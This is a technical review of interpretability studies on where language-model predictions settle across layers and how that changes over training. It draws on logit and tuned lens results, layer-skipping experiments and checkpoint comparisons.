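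Suppression can make a model either more or less confident. In some Pythia models, the decoded distribution became more spread out in the final layers, and Lad and colleagues suggest that these layers may be correcting overconfidence. Such a correction lowers the training loss even if the top token never changes. Suppose there are two possible next tokens, and a model gives the top token a probability of 0.99 but is right only 90% of the time. Lowering that probability to 0.90 cuts the average loss from about 0.47 to about 0.33.

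*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) has since described the first stage more precisely. It traced the joining of English word fragments in Llama2-7B to layer 1, where attention carries a signal from the earlier fragments to the last one and the MLP combines it with that fragment's own embedding. The idea of late layers as voters also fits the skipping experiments in Llama 3.1 70B, where late layers affected the output but not each other. It fits the parenthesis errors less well, because a single missing voter should rarely matter so much.

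### When late layers change the answer

Later layers sometimes reverse the answer. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models up to 40 worked examples of a classification task. The labels were correct in some prompts and consistently wrong in others, for instance with every positive review marked negative. Answers read from the early layers with the logit lens were about equally accurate for both kinds of prompt. Accuracy diverged at a "critical layer", where it began to fall for the prompts with wrong labels. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on almost every dataset.

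They then switched off everything after layer 16 in GPT-J, or only the attention or only the MLPs. Average accuracy on 14 datasets was as follows:

| What remains | After wrong examples | After correct examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| No layers after 16 | 47.7% | 64.0% |
| No attention after 16 | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| No MLPs after 16 | 38.0% | 65.8% |

Late attention was responsible for nearly all of the harm. Halawi and colleagues identified heads, the separate units within an attention layer, that copy the labels of similar earlier examples. Removing five of these heads reduced the accuracy gap between correct and wrong examples by 38.9% on average. The benefit of stopping early was about 10 percentage points in GPT-J but less than one in the larger GPT-NeoX, which is within the margin of error.

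"Overthinking" is a fair name if the goal is to classify reviews correctly. But the model was trained to predict text, and in a document that labels every positive review negative, the next label will probably be wrong too, so the late layers are improving the text prediction. After correct examples, the last 12 layers of GPT-J added only 1.5 points, so they did very little for this task.

Models can miscount the letters in a word even when the right count can be read from their internal state. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", with the correct answers split evenly between 1, 2 and 3. Most of the models did little better than guessing. But simple linear classifiers trained on the internal state at the word's last token recovered the right count more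 than 80% of the time at most layers, including in cases where the model went on to answer wrongly.

Datta and colleagues attribute the wrong answers mainly to the last two layers. They tracked the gap between the probability of the model's wrong answer and that of the correct one. In Qwen2.5-3B, which almost always answers "1", the MLP in the second-to-last layer widened this gap by about 4 percentage points, attention in the last layer by 9, and the last MLP by 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last MLP caused nearly all of the widening. Larger and instruction-tuned versions showed much the same pattern.

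These gaps don't show that the correct answer was ever more probable than the wrong one. The measurements cover only prompts that the model got wrong, so the gap has to be positive by the end, and it will be near zero at any layer where neither number has much probability yet. In a separate, more convincing experiment, the researchers took activations from a prompt where the model favoured the right count and inserted them while the model processed an altered prompt. For one late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B, this made the right count less likely rather than more.

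Some of the information is also lost before the final layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, classifiers were less accurate at the last token of the prompt, where the model must answer, than at the word itself. Datta and colleagues make a strong case that models fail to use a count they have encoded, but a weaker case that models first settle on the right answer and then discard it.

### Idle capacity or necessary refinement?

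Late layers do useful work by the standard of the training loss, even if they look idle when the test is whether the right option still ranks first. Removing them makes predictions steadily worse, and for some digits and parentheses a single layer can be essential. Csordás and colleagues call it wasteful to spend half of a network on matching probabilities, because only the few most likely tokens matter in most applications. That is a reasonable complaint about what the layers are for, but it is more defensible to say that late layers in many models do little long, step-by-step computation, in which each layer needs the result of the one before, than to call them inactive.

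Some measures of effective depth seem to support a much stronger claim. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, compare the residual stream at every pair of layers, using a similarity score between 0 and 1. Their formula reduces to

D = L² / S

where L is the number of layers and S is the sum of the similarities over all ordered pairs, including each layer with itself. If no two layers were alike, S would equal L and D would be L. If all the layers were identical, D would be 1. For models with at least 7 billion parameters and 32 to 64 layers, D was between 1.15 and 2.30, which could easily give the impression that they use only one or two layers.

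But D has to be low in any network that keeps adding to the same stream. Imagine that every layer adds an update of equal size that has nothing in common with the others. The stream after layer 20 still contains all ten updates that were there after layer 10, plus ten new ones, so the similarity between the two is 10/20. In general it is l/m for layers l < m. Adding up all the pairs gives S = L(L+1)/2, and therefore

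D = 2L / (L+1)

which is always below 2. A 32-layer model in which no layer repeated another's work would score only 1.94.

The trained Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 layers, has a D of about 1.47. Fifteen of the sixteen models that Gahtan and colleagues measured fall below their own reference value, mainly because the updates from different layers are similar. This is some evidence of redundancy, but a version of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights has an even lower D, about 1.12. Dividing D by the number of layers also doesn't give the share of layers in use. For the trained Llama, that share would be less than 5%, and no pruning experiment described here comes close to removing the other 95% without ruining the model.

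## Do harder or later-learned examples settle in later layers?

In image classifiers, answers tend to settle in later layers for pictures that the network learns late in training and for pictures that it often gets wrong. The language model Pythia 12B shows a similar link between when it learns a multiple-choice question and the layer where its answer settles. It is less clear whether language models use more layers for harder problems, because results have varied with the task and with how researchers measured depth.

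### Prediction depth in image classifiers

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, measured how many layers a classifier needs for each picture. At each layer, a nearest-neighbour probe finds the 30 training pictures whose internal states are closest to the picture's and predicts their most common class. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which this prediction always matches the network's final answer. This is the settling-layer formula with a different decoder, plus a layer 0 for pictures the probe can already classify from the raw pixels.

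They considered using a trained linear classifier as the probe instead, but in the VGG16 network such a classifier could separate all the training pictures by class after the first layer. Nearly every training picture would then have counted as settled almost immediately, because the classifier, rather than the network, would have been separating the classes.

Baldock and colleagues studied two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and VGG16, and a plain MLP with seven hidden layers. They used pictures from CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 (animals and objects in 10 and 100 classes), Fashion MNIST (clothing) and SVHN (house numbers). For each pairing of network and dataset, they trained 250 copies of the network, each on a random 90% of the training pictures, so each picture was held out from about 25 copies.

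In ResNet18, average prediction depth was lowest for Fashion MNIST, followed by SVHN, CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, which is roughly how a person would rank them from easiest to hardest. The same pictures tended to have high depths in different training runs and in different networks. Agreement was stronger between the two convolutional networks than between VGG16 and the MLP, so a picture's depth depends partly on the type of network.

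Held-out pictures that settled early were more likely to be classified correctly, and the retrained copies agreed on them more. Baldock and colleagues measured agreement on each picture as the share of copies that chose the most common class. The lowest agreement they observed at each average depth fell roughly in a straight line as depth increased. However, some pictures settled early on the same wrong class in many copies.

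To measure learning order, they recorded the earliest training step from which the network's prediction for a picture always matched its final prediction:

t* = min{ t : y(t′) = y(T) for every t′ from t to T }

Here y(t) is the prediction after training step t, and T is the last step. On all four datasets, pictures with low prediction depth reached their final prediction earlier in training, on average.

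The researchers saw the same parallel when they gave random labels to 40% of the CIFAR10 training pictures. Early in training, the network put the mislabelled pictures in their original classes, and it learned the random labels only later. In the finished network, the original class similarly got the most votes in earlier layers, and the random label got the most in later ones.

### Long computations and close contests

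An example can have a late prediction depth because its top two classes have close scores, without needing a longer computation. Suppose the two scores are 5.0 and 4.9 after some layer. A later layer that shifts one score by 0.2 can change the answer, but the same shift would not overturn a lead of 3.0. Examples with close scores will therefore tend to settle late in any network whose layers keep adjusting the scores. They are also the examples on which a retrained copy of the network is most likely to give a different answer.

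The measurements fit this explanation. In VGG16 on CIFAR10, prediction depth correlated at −0.70 with the logarithm of the final lead, so images with smaller leads tended to settle later.

Baldock and colleagues then tried to shrink the leads by changing how they trained the network. They taught VGG16 to tell horses from deer, using 4,096 pictures. They replaced the usual cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the correct class's lead grows, with a hinge loss that reaches zero as soon as the correct class is ahead. They also replaced noisy updates on small batches with very small updates calculated from all the pictures at once.

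| Loss | Updates | Average lead | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Small batches | 16 | 87.6% |
| Cross-entropy | All pictures | 11 | 86.7% |
| Hinge | Small batches | 0.06 | 83.9% |
| Hinge | All pictures | 0.0002 | 69.5% |

The two classes stayed mixed until the last few layers only in the fourth network, which had both changes. With the hinge loss alone, the lead fell more than 200-fold, but settling didn't move to the end. This is one of the few experiments that directly test what causes settling, and it shows that the loss and the optimiser can affect where predictions settle. But the fourth network was also much less accurate, and the votes in most of its hidden layers were barely better than in an untrained network. Its late settling may therefore be a sign that it had learned little, so the experiment can't show whether training favours early or late solutions of equal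 quality.

Prediction depth also depends on whether the picture was in the training set. A bird flying against a blue sky tends to settle early as an airplane when held out of training, but late as a bird when included. Ostriches show the opposite pattern, settling late when held out and early when included. For the 100 most extreme pictures with the ostrich pattern, the probe at layer 4 of ResNet18 was right 98% of the time and the full network only 25%. Baldock and colleagues selected these pictures for being extreme, so layer 4's advantage wouldn't carry over to ordinary pictures. The result does show that late layers can overturn a correct answer in image classifiers too.

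### Learning order in a language model

Belrose and colleagues looked for the same link in Pythia 12B, which has 143 evenly spaced public checkpoints. They gave each checkpoint the same multiple-choice questions, without worked examples, and recorded at what point in training the model's answer to each question stopped changing. They then applied the tuned lens to the final checkpoint and found, for each question, the layer after which the top answer stayed the same. The table gives the rank correlation between the two measures, with the tuned lens and with the logit lens. A correlation of 1 would mean that both measures put the questions in exactly the same order.

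| Task | What it tests | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PiQA | Physical common sense | 0.660 | 0.620 | 76.1% |
| QQP | Whether two questions match | 0.585 | −0.340 | 0.381 (F1 score) |
| ARC-Easy | School science | 0.577 | 0.500 | 69.7% |
| SST-2 | Sentiment of film reviews | 0.555 | 0.292 | 64.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 0.547 | 0.485 | 32.4% |
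| SciQ | Science questions | 0.530 | 0.505 | 91.9% |
| WinoGrande | What a pronoun refers to | 0.517 | 0.537 | 63.9% |
| LogiQA | Logical reasoning | 0.498 | 0.277 | 21.4% |
| QNLI | Whether a text answers a question | 0.409 | −0.099 | 53.0% |
| MNLI | Whether one sentence implies another | 0.395 | 0.435 | 40.4% |
| RTE | Whether a text implies a sentence | 0.156 | 0.347 | 60.0% |

With the tuned lens, answers that became fixed later in training also settled in later layers on every task. The logit lens gave the same result on nine of the eleven tasks but the opposite result on QQP and QNLI, so the finding depends somewhat on which lens is used.

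"Learned" is also too strong a word for these questions. On LogiQA, Pythia 12B scored slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, yet the correlation was about 0.5. The two measures can therefore agree on when an answer stops changing even if the model never becomes able to do the task. One possible reason is that the model leans towards one option by default, so questions that end on that option may reach it early both in training and in the layers.

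If late settling reflects difficulty, wrong answers should settle later than right ones. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (Kim, Yoo and Oh, 2025) tested this with the tuned lens on five Llama, Vicuna and Mistral models and 11 multiple-choice datasets, some in more than one version. Wrong answers were positively correlated with late settling in 81 of the 85 pairs of model and dataset version, but the correlation was above 0.3 in only 27. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation. On average, the probability of the chosen letter jumped at about the same layers whether the answer was right or wrong.

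The answer format could explain much of this, because every answer was a single letter. The jump may come where the model converts its choice into a letter, which could happen at the same point for easy and hard questions. Kim and colleagues suggest that more capable models might adapt their depth more, because in some models the gap between right and wrong answers was wider on tasks the model did well. But the larger models they tested showed no significant trend of this kind.

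The evidence that extra layers help with difficult cases is better for transformers that classify rows of tables. *When Does Depth Help?* tracked predictions through the 24 layers of TabPFN-3 on 272 datasets. About 72% of predictions had settled by layer 9, and they settled later on datasets where the model was less accurate relative to guessing. Rows that lay close to more than one class also gained more accuracy between layer 9 and the last layer than clearly separated rows did. This gain shows that the later layers improved accuracy on difficult cases, whereas late settling alone might only mean that the top answers were nearly tied.

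### Harder problems and the depth score

A problem with several dependent steps might need more layers than a simple one, since each step must wait for the result of the one before. Csordás and colleagues tested this with the version of their layer-skipping experiment that counts only effects on later tokens. If e(l) is the average effect of skipping layer l, the depth score is

d = Σ l · e(l) / Σ e(l)

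The score, d, is the average layer number, weighted by each layer's importance. In a four-layer model with importances of 4, 3, 2 and 1, d is 20/10 = 2. If a harder problem changed the importances to 1, 2, 3 and 4, d would rise to 30/10 = 3.

They calculated the score for 20 random problems at each difficulty level of MATH, a set of competition problems. They did the same for each number of steps in MQuAKE, whose questions require the model to chain several facts together. The score did not rise with difficulty or with the number of steps in Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.1 8B or the Qwen 3 models. Hu and colleagues also found no consistent effect of difficulty with their own measures.

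Csordás and colleagues also tested individual prompts. They replaced a token's internal state with an uninformative average at each layer in turn, to find when the model no longer needed that token. In a multi-step arithmetic problem given to Llama 3.1 8B, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of the network. The numbers used in later steps did not stay important for longer, though they should have if the model were working through the steps layer by layer.

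Small transformers trained from scratch on arithmetic did use more layers for later steps. They also used more layers on the answer when the training loss excluded the question, perhaps because they no longer had to use capacity to predict unpredictable text. By contrast, fine-tuning all the weights of Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic had little effect beyond the last one or two tokens before the answer. The comparison suggests that pretraining affects how a model uses its depth, but it relies on close inspection of a handful of prompts.

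### Family puzzles with 2 to 10 steps

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, from Microsoft Research, reached a different result with a more tightly controlled task. It tested models on short stories about families. In one, Michael has a son called John, and John has a sister called Elizabeth, so Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. Working that out takes two steps, or "hops", and the longest stories took ten. Every story ended just before the answer, which was always one token from a list of 14 family words. There were 100 stories for each number of hops, and the models ranged from the smallest GPT-2 to the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4.

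In every model, the logit lens began to give family words a high probability about two thirds of the way through the layers. In most smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for short and long stories, but in Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, it began to rise several layers earlier for short stories. The layer where accuracy begins to rise is measured across many stories, so it isn't quite the layer where any single prediction settles.

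The last layers sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. In Phi-4-Reasoning, accuracy on the ten-hop stories reached up to 50% in the intermediate layers but fell to 10% at the output, where the model often predicted a blank to fill in. The researchers think this may be partly because the prompts lacked the chat format the model was trained on.

They also tracked when information from each relation reached the answer. They changed one relation in a story, such as "brother" to "father", and kept the cases where the model's prediction changed. They then ran the altered story again but restored the original internal state at one token and one layer. If g is the score of the original answer minus the score of the new one, the effect is

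recovery = (g_restored − g_altered) / (g_original − g_altered)

with negative values set to zero. A recovery of 1 means that restoring this one state brought back the full original gap. If restoring the changed word no longer helps at some layer, its information has already passed to other tokens. If restoring the last token helps, the information has arrived there.

In longer stories, information generally left the changed word at an earlier layer. It also tended to reach the last token at an earlier layer, but not in stories with a wider mix of relations. So the pretrained models seem to have handled longer chains partly by starting to combine information in earlier layers.

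### What fine-tuning changed

The Microsoft team then trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 of these stories, computing the loss only on the answer. One version used LoRA, which trains small additions to the existing weights, here only in the attention layers. The other updated every weight. Both learned to solve new stories of the lengths used in training.

With LoRA, the models still reached correct answers at similar layers for every number of hops. With full fine-tuning, family words became readable at much earlier layers, especially in larger models, and accuracy rose at later layers for harder stories than for easier ones. In the restoration experiment, both kinds of fine-tuned model used more layers to combine information in longer stories, and the fully fine-tuned models used more layers overall.

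Training did move readable answers to earlier layers in this case, but full fine-tuning raised GPT-2 Large's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 15.6 to more than 1,000 (lower is better), whereas with LoRA it was 15.7. The fully fine-tuned models also did worse on stories of 11 to 15 hops, while the LoRA models did well. The researchers suggest that a model that must still predict ordinary text has fewer layers free for the puzzle. If so, the early answers reflect a much narrower task and may not indicate a general tendency to finish early.

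### Why the results disagree

The choice of task is part of the explanation. The difficulty levels in MATH only roughly track how many dependent steps the model must complete for any one token, while each hop in the family stories adds exactly one relation. Counting hops isn't a perfect control, because more hops also mean a longer story. The choice of task also can't be the whole explanation, since MQuAKE questions are grouped by number of steps too, and their depth scores were still flat.

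Answer length also matters. The depth score combines many positions in an answer, so a few demanding tokens would barely change it, as with the dataset-wide figures of Hu and colleagues. MQuAKE answers do contain such tokens, since Gupta and colleagues found that the first token settled late for facts from that dataset. The family stories avoid this problem because their answers are one token long.

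The most important difference is probably the measure. The depth score counts only effects on later tokens, so it misses any work that late layers do on the current token. A one-token answer has no later tokens. If a model handles a longer chain by combining information in earlier layers, the depth score could stay flat or fall.

The Microsoft team also applied two of the older measures to the family stories, the size of each layer's update and its similarity to the residual stream. For pretrained models, the differences between short and long stories were small and inconsistent, even though the lens had shown a clear difference in some of the same models. Changing the measure can therefore be enough to make the effect disappear.

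The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Harder problems don't seem to shift the main work of combining information into the second half of these language models, but some models reach correct answers several layers sooner when the problem is easy. The evidence that easy problems are answered sooner is limited to one kind of puzzle and models of at most 14 billion parameters.

### From learning order to movement during training

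Examples learned earlier in training also settle in earlier layers, but this doesn't show that each example moves to earlier layers as training continues. Baldock and colleagues compared different pictures in finished networks. Belrose and colleagues compared different questions, and although they had 143 checkpoints, they measured settling only at the last one.

Take three invented questions in a 12-layer model:

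| Question | Step when learned | Settling layer at the end | History 1: layer when learned | History 2: layer when learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| B | 5,000 | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| C | 20,000 | 11 | 12 | 9 |

The order of learning matches the order of settling perfectly. After the model learned each question, the question moved to an earlier layer in history 1 and to a later layer in history 2. Both histories end in the same model, so we can't infer from its correlation which one happened. The questions might also never have moved, if A was easy enough that the model learned it quickly and needed few layers for it from the start.

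Averages over checkpoints can mislead too. In history 1, the average settling layer of the learned questions is 6 at step 1,000, when the model has learned only A. By the end of training, it is (4 + 8 + 11)/3, or about 7.7. The average rises even though every question has moved to an earlier layer, because the model learned the harder questions after A and they settle in later layers. Checkpoint studies therefore need to follow the same examples throughout training.

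## Does the settling layer move earlier as training goes on?

Nobody appears to have measured the settling layer over a large sample of ordinary text at many checkpoints of one pretraining run. The closest studies follow a few prompts, compare pairs of words, or measure how much layers depend on one another. None finds a general shift toward earlier layers, and some of their results suggest the opposite.

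### Following predictions across checkpoints

*LensLapse* applies the logit lens to 38 checkpoints of Pythia-70M, a six-layer model. Given the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of", the model first output "Tokyo" at step 8,000, when "Tokyo" ranked first only at layer 6. At the end of training, step 143,000, it ranked first at layers 5 and 6, so the settling layer had moved from layer 6 to layer 5.

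The path between those two checkpoints was erratic. "Tokyo" was the top prediction at only 10 of the 38 checkpoints, and it was not the top prediction for most of the period between steps 12,000 and 56,000. At checkpoints where another word ranked first, the settling layer was for that word. Even at the end, "Tokyo" had a probability of only 0.082, so a small change in a competing word's score could have reversed the shift. Some answers reached the top rank but had lost it by the end of training, such as "oxygen" after "Water is made of hydrogen and", which became the top prediction at step 8,000.

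The measured trend also depends on the starting checkpoint. At step 64, five very common tokens, including "the" and the comma, made up 67% of the top predictions across all layers and positions for 16 prompts. By step 512, the top five made up 36%. Because so many early predictions are default tokens, a measurement that began at step 64 would probably show the settling layer rising at first.

Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026), in *Copy First, Translate Later*, trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on nine languages and saved 200 checkpoints. They asked it to translate single words, and early in training it often copied the original word instead. At each layer, they used the logit lens to calculate

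m(l) = log p(translation) − log p(original word)

and then measured how much each layer changed this margin. A few layers strongly favoured copying. Most of the others gave the translation a small advantage, which was larger in layers near the output and grew as training progressed. This doesn't look like a decision moving into the early layers. However, a margin between two words can't tell us when either became the top prediction in the whole vocabulary.

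### Changes after pretraining

The best evidence on settling itself compares finished base models with their instruction-tuned versions. *The Convergence Gap* measured, in six pairs, the KL divergence between each layer's decoded distribution and the model's final one. In the instruction-tuned models, the decoded distributions stayed further from the final one until later layers.

More confident final predictions could produce this result without any delay, so the study also compared tokens with similar final confidence, entropy and lead over the second choice. The late layers of the instruction-tuned models were still further from their final distributions than those of the base models, by 0.43 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) with the logit lens and 0.76 with the tuned lens. Replacing a base model's late MLPs with those of its tuned version increased the late-layer divergence by 0.34 nats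 on average, while replacing early or middle MLPs slightly reduced it.

The size of the delay depends on the text. On text generated by the tuned models, the matched difference between the two versions was 0.55 nats. On text from the base models, it was only 0.03 nats, with an uncertainty interval that included zero, although the matching was less exact in that test. Part of the delay may be specific to assistant-style text.

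Other kinds of later training had different effects. Hu and colleagues found no increase in effective depth after training on long chains of reasoning, and full fine-tuning on family puzzles made answers readable earlier. The pretraining method also matters. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) compared ordinary models with models that gained layers during training. In intermediate layers decoded with a tuned lens, the grown models' top five tokens overlapped less with their final top five than the ordinary models' did. So the architecture doesn't fix where predictions settle, and training doesn't always move that point in the same direction.

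### Layers become more dependent on one another

Kim and Lim found that, as training goes on, the correction each layer adds comes to depend more on what the other layers did. If training favoured shallow computation, we might expect these corrections to become independent instead.

Take two layers, i and j, with j coming later, and let g(h) be the update that a layer adds when it receives the state h. The connected component of the two layers is

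δ(h) = g_j(h + g_i(h)) − g_j(h)

The connected component is layer j's update when layer i has run, minus its update when layer i is skipped. Suppose the state is the single number 4, layer i adds 2, and layer j adds half of whatever it receives. Layer j adds 3 if layer i has run and 2 if it hasn't, so the connected component is 1. If layer j added 3 in both cases, the component would be 0.

With more layers, the aim is to isolate what happens only when all of them act together. For a set of layers T, let F^S(h) be the state after running only the layers in a subset S, in their usual order. The connected component is then

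U_T(h) = Σ (−1)^(|T|−|S|) · F^S(h)

where the sum runs over every subset S of T, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of layers in S. For three layers, this means taking the result of running all three, subtracting the result for each pair, adding the result for each single layer, and subtracting the original state. If layer 3 adds 1 for each earlier layer that has run, the three-layer component is 0, because the two contributions are separate. If layer 3 adds 1 only when both earlier layers have run, the component is 1.

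Kim and Lim divided the length of this vector by the length of the last layer's update when all the earlier layers in the set are present. In the two-layer example, the result is 1/3. They calculated this ratio for every run of two to six adjacent layers in seven models, using Wikipedia text, and compared the last checkpoint with the earliest available one, which for the Pythia models was the random initialisation.

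| Model | Two layers, start to end | Ratio | Six layers, start to end | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.35 to 0.62 | 1.76 | 0.02 to 0.98 | 47.1 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.43 to 0.69 | 1.62 | 0.06 to 1.38 | 23.6 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.35 to 0.58 | 1.66 | 0.02 to 1.23 | 60.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.30 to 0.55 | 1.82 | 0.02 to 0.81 | 52.7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.30 to 0.54 | 1.80 | 0.02 to 1.40 | 64.4 |
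| OLMo-1B | 0.39 to 0.80 | 2.05 | 0.07 to 1.08 | 16.5 |
| Amber-7B | 0.30 to 0.52 | 1.71 | 0.03 to 0.37 | 14.1 |

The measure rose in all 35 combinations of model and number of layers, to between 1.62 and 64.4 times its starting value. In Pythia-1.4B, the rise began only after about 2.1 billion tokens of training.

The largest ratios exaggerate the change because they start from values close to zero. The measure also doesn't adjust for the size of the earlier layers' updates. If every update doubled relative to the stream and nothing else changed, the two-layer measure would roughly double, but the six-layer measure would grow about 32-fold because the doubling compounds across the five earlier layers. One modest change could therefore account for much of the pattern, and the 35 results aren't independent of one another.

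The connected components do affect predictions. Kim and Lim subtracted each one from the stream, then did the same with a random vector of the same length and compared the damage. Removing the connected component did more harm in all 35 cases. For runs of three layers in Pythia-6.9B, removing it multiplied perplexity by 809, while removing the random vector multiplied perplexity by 2.0. The differences were much smaller in Amber-7B, where the factors for runs of four layers were 1.1 and 1.04.

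In Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, the dependence became concentrated in a band of early interior layers. Deleting layers 5 to 8, the four-layer block with the strongest dependence, raised perplexity from 34.7 to about 16,000, while deleting layers 18 to 21, the block with the weakest dependence, raised it only to 156.

These results are good evidence against a drift toward independent refinements, but they don't show whether answers settle earlier or later. If the first three layers of a six-layer model came to depend strongly on one another and together produced "Paris" at layer 3, with the last three adding little, the answer would settle early. If the same dependence developed among the last three layers instead, the answer would settle late. The pattern in Pythia-410M is compatible with the first case.

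### Where the changes are largest

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) also followed Pythia-410M through training. It measured how spread out the tokens' internal states are within a prompt, and how sharply the path from one token's state to the next turns. The middle layers changed most, as their states became less spread out and the path between them turned less sharply. The earliest layers changed little after the initial phase of training.

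If summary statistics for the first few layers stop changing early in training, later training is unlikely to move much new computation into those layers. Any shift toward earlier settling would then have to come mostly from the middle layers. This is only indirect evidence, though, because what a layer represents can change while its summary statistics stay the same.

*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) found a top-down pattern in how layers compress as models learn individual tasks. The study estimated how many directions the states at each layer effectively occupy. This number fell to a minimum during training, and at that point the layers nearest the output were the most compressed in all 32 combinations of eight tasks and four model sizes. After the model had learned the task, the last layer stayed compressed while the middle layers spread out again.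 The study did not measure settling, but if predictions followed the same course, they would become readable first near the output and then in lower layers, as "Tokyo" did in Pythia-70M.

Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, tested how sensitive the output is to errors at different layers. They split a layer's internal state into components, kept only some of them, and ran the rest of the model on this approximation. They did this at six layers and eight checkpoints in each of seven models, including three Pythia models and OLMo-1B.

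The researchers chose the components in several ways. When they chose them to reconstruct the internal state accurately, the average layer, weighted by how much the output changed, moved later during training in six of the seven models. When they chose them to preserve what a simple decoder could read, it moved later in all seven. The median shifts were small, at 0.34 and 0.25 respectively on the scale of the six sampled layers. When they chose them to preserve the model's own output, the pattern differed between models.

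So the output became relatively more sensitive to errors in the later layers, at least under two of the criteria. This doesn't support the idea that late layers matter less as training continues. But late states may also have become harder to approximate, and Bernas and colleagues caution that they can't tell from their results when any particular component started to matter.

### Readable answers that don't reach the output

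*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) has results that could easily look like answers moving to earlier layers. Ravulapalli and Chadha gave models a list of names and assigned tasks, followed by distracting text and a question about one of the names. They then trained a simple classifier to read the correct task from the model's internal state.

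In Pythia-1.4B, the classifier's accuracy at a fixed middle layer rose at every checkpoint tested. In a separate implementation, classifier accuracy rose from 26% to 97%, while the model's own accuracy reached only 61%. The gap in classifier accuracy between the best layer and the final layer also grew to about 32 percentage points.

The classifier learned from the correct answers, whereas the settling layer depends on the answer the model eventually gives. On questions the finished model got wrong, the classifier still recovered the correct task 95% of the time. Training had made the correct answer easier to find in the middle of the network, but the model still settled on a different one for these questions.

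An intervention helps separate the two. The researchers pushed an intermediate state toward the correct task, using the known answer to choose the direction. In Pythia-1.4B, this corrected 9 of 324 errors at step 1,000, 239 of 298 at step 8,000, and 241 of 271 at the end of training. So by step 8,000, a strong enough signal partway through the network could usually change the output. When they used the classifier's answer instead, corrections kept growing, from 56 at step 8,000 to 174 at the end. The classifier may have become more accurate, or the model may have become more responsive to the push, but we can't tell which from the available counts.

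### A lens can move while the hidden state stays still

The logit lens has a further problem when we use it to compare checkpoints, because the unembedding also changes during training. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, write a token's score as h · w, where h is the final hidden state and w is the token's row in the unembedding. Between two checkpoints, the score changes by

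Δscore = Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

The first term comes from the change in the hidden state, the second from the change in the unembedding, and the third from both changing together. We can't tell from the score alone how much each contributed. Intermediate layers have the same problem, because the lens uses the same unembedding matrix there.

For example, suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, which are (2, 1) after a middle layer and (3, 4) after the last, and ignore normalisation. At an early checkpoint, the unembedding row for "Paris" is (0, 1) and the row for "Rome" is (1, 0). "Rome" wins by 2 to 1 at the middle layer and "Paris" wins by 4 to 3 at the end, so the answer settles at the last layer. By a later checkpoint, the row for "Paris" has become (1, 1) and nothing else has changed. "Paris" now wins by 3 to 2 at the middle layer and by 7 to 3 at the end. Under the logit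 lens, the answer settles earlier, even though the hidden states are the same.

At step 1,000 of Pythia-1B's training, the final-layer hidden state after "The keys to the cabinet" gives "is" a higher score than "are" with that checkpoint's unembedding. Replacing it with the unembedding from the end of training gives "are" the higher score. On a set of similar sentences, this replacement raised accuracy from 80% to 92.5%.

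In the Pythia models, the unembedding reorganised most between steps 512 and about 1,600 (roughly 0.4 to 1.1% of training). By step 512, a classifier almost always identified from Pythia-6.9B's final hidden state whether the subject was singular or plural, but the model's choice of verb was still no better than chance. Later in training, the unembedding that best decoded a checkpoint's states was its own or a neighbouring checkpoint's. The confound is therefore most serious early in training, when many abilities first appear in the output.

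He and colleagues also trained small models that differed only in how fast the unembedding learned. With a faster unembedding, the model's output caught up sooner with what a classifier could read from the hidden state. All the models finished with losses within 0.06 nats of one another. The point in training when an answer first becomes readable through the unembedding can therefore depend on a setting that has little effect on the final loss.

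### What a direct test would look like

A direct test could run the same held-out text through the public Pythia, OLMo or Amber checkpoints and calculate the settling layer at each checkpoint with three decoders.

The checkpoint's own logit lens shows at which layer the current unembedding can read the final answer. Applying one checkpoint's unembedding to the states from all checkpoints removes the effect of changes in that matrix. In the two-number example, using the later unembedding at both checkpoints gives the same settling layer, so the apparent shift disappears. The reverse test, keeping the states fixed and swapping the unembeddings, shows how much the unembedding alone can move the settling layer.

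But a fixed decoder can become outdated, because a model can store the same information along different directions at different checkpoints. When Ravulapalli and Chadha followed a model through reinforcement learning on code, the accuracy of a classifier trained on the base model fell from 86% to 71%. With classifiers retrained at each checkpoint, accuracy fell only to 79%, so about half of the apparent loss came from using an old decoder. He et al. had a related problem with their swapped unembedding. After they rotated the final matrix to align as closely as possible with the early one, accuracy on the verb sentences fell from 92.5% to 56.6%.

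The third decoder should therefore be a new tuned lens for each checkpoint. This can follow changes in direction, but it might also become better at predicting the output before the model has computed it. Comparing all three would help to separate the explanations:

| Own logit lens | Fixed unembedding | Retrained tuned lens | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | Earlier | The hidden states contain the final prediction in readable form sooner |
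| Earlier | No change | No change | The unembedding changed |
| Earlier | Erratic | Earlier | The states changed direction, and the fixed decoder is out of date |
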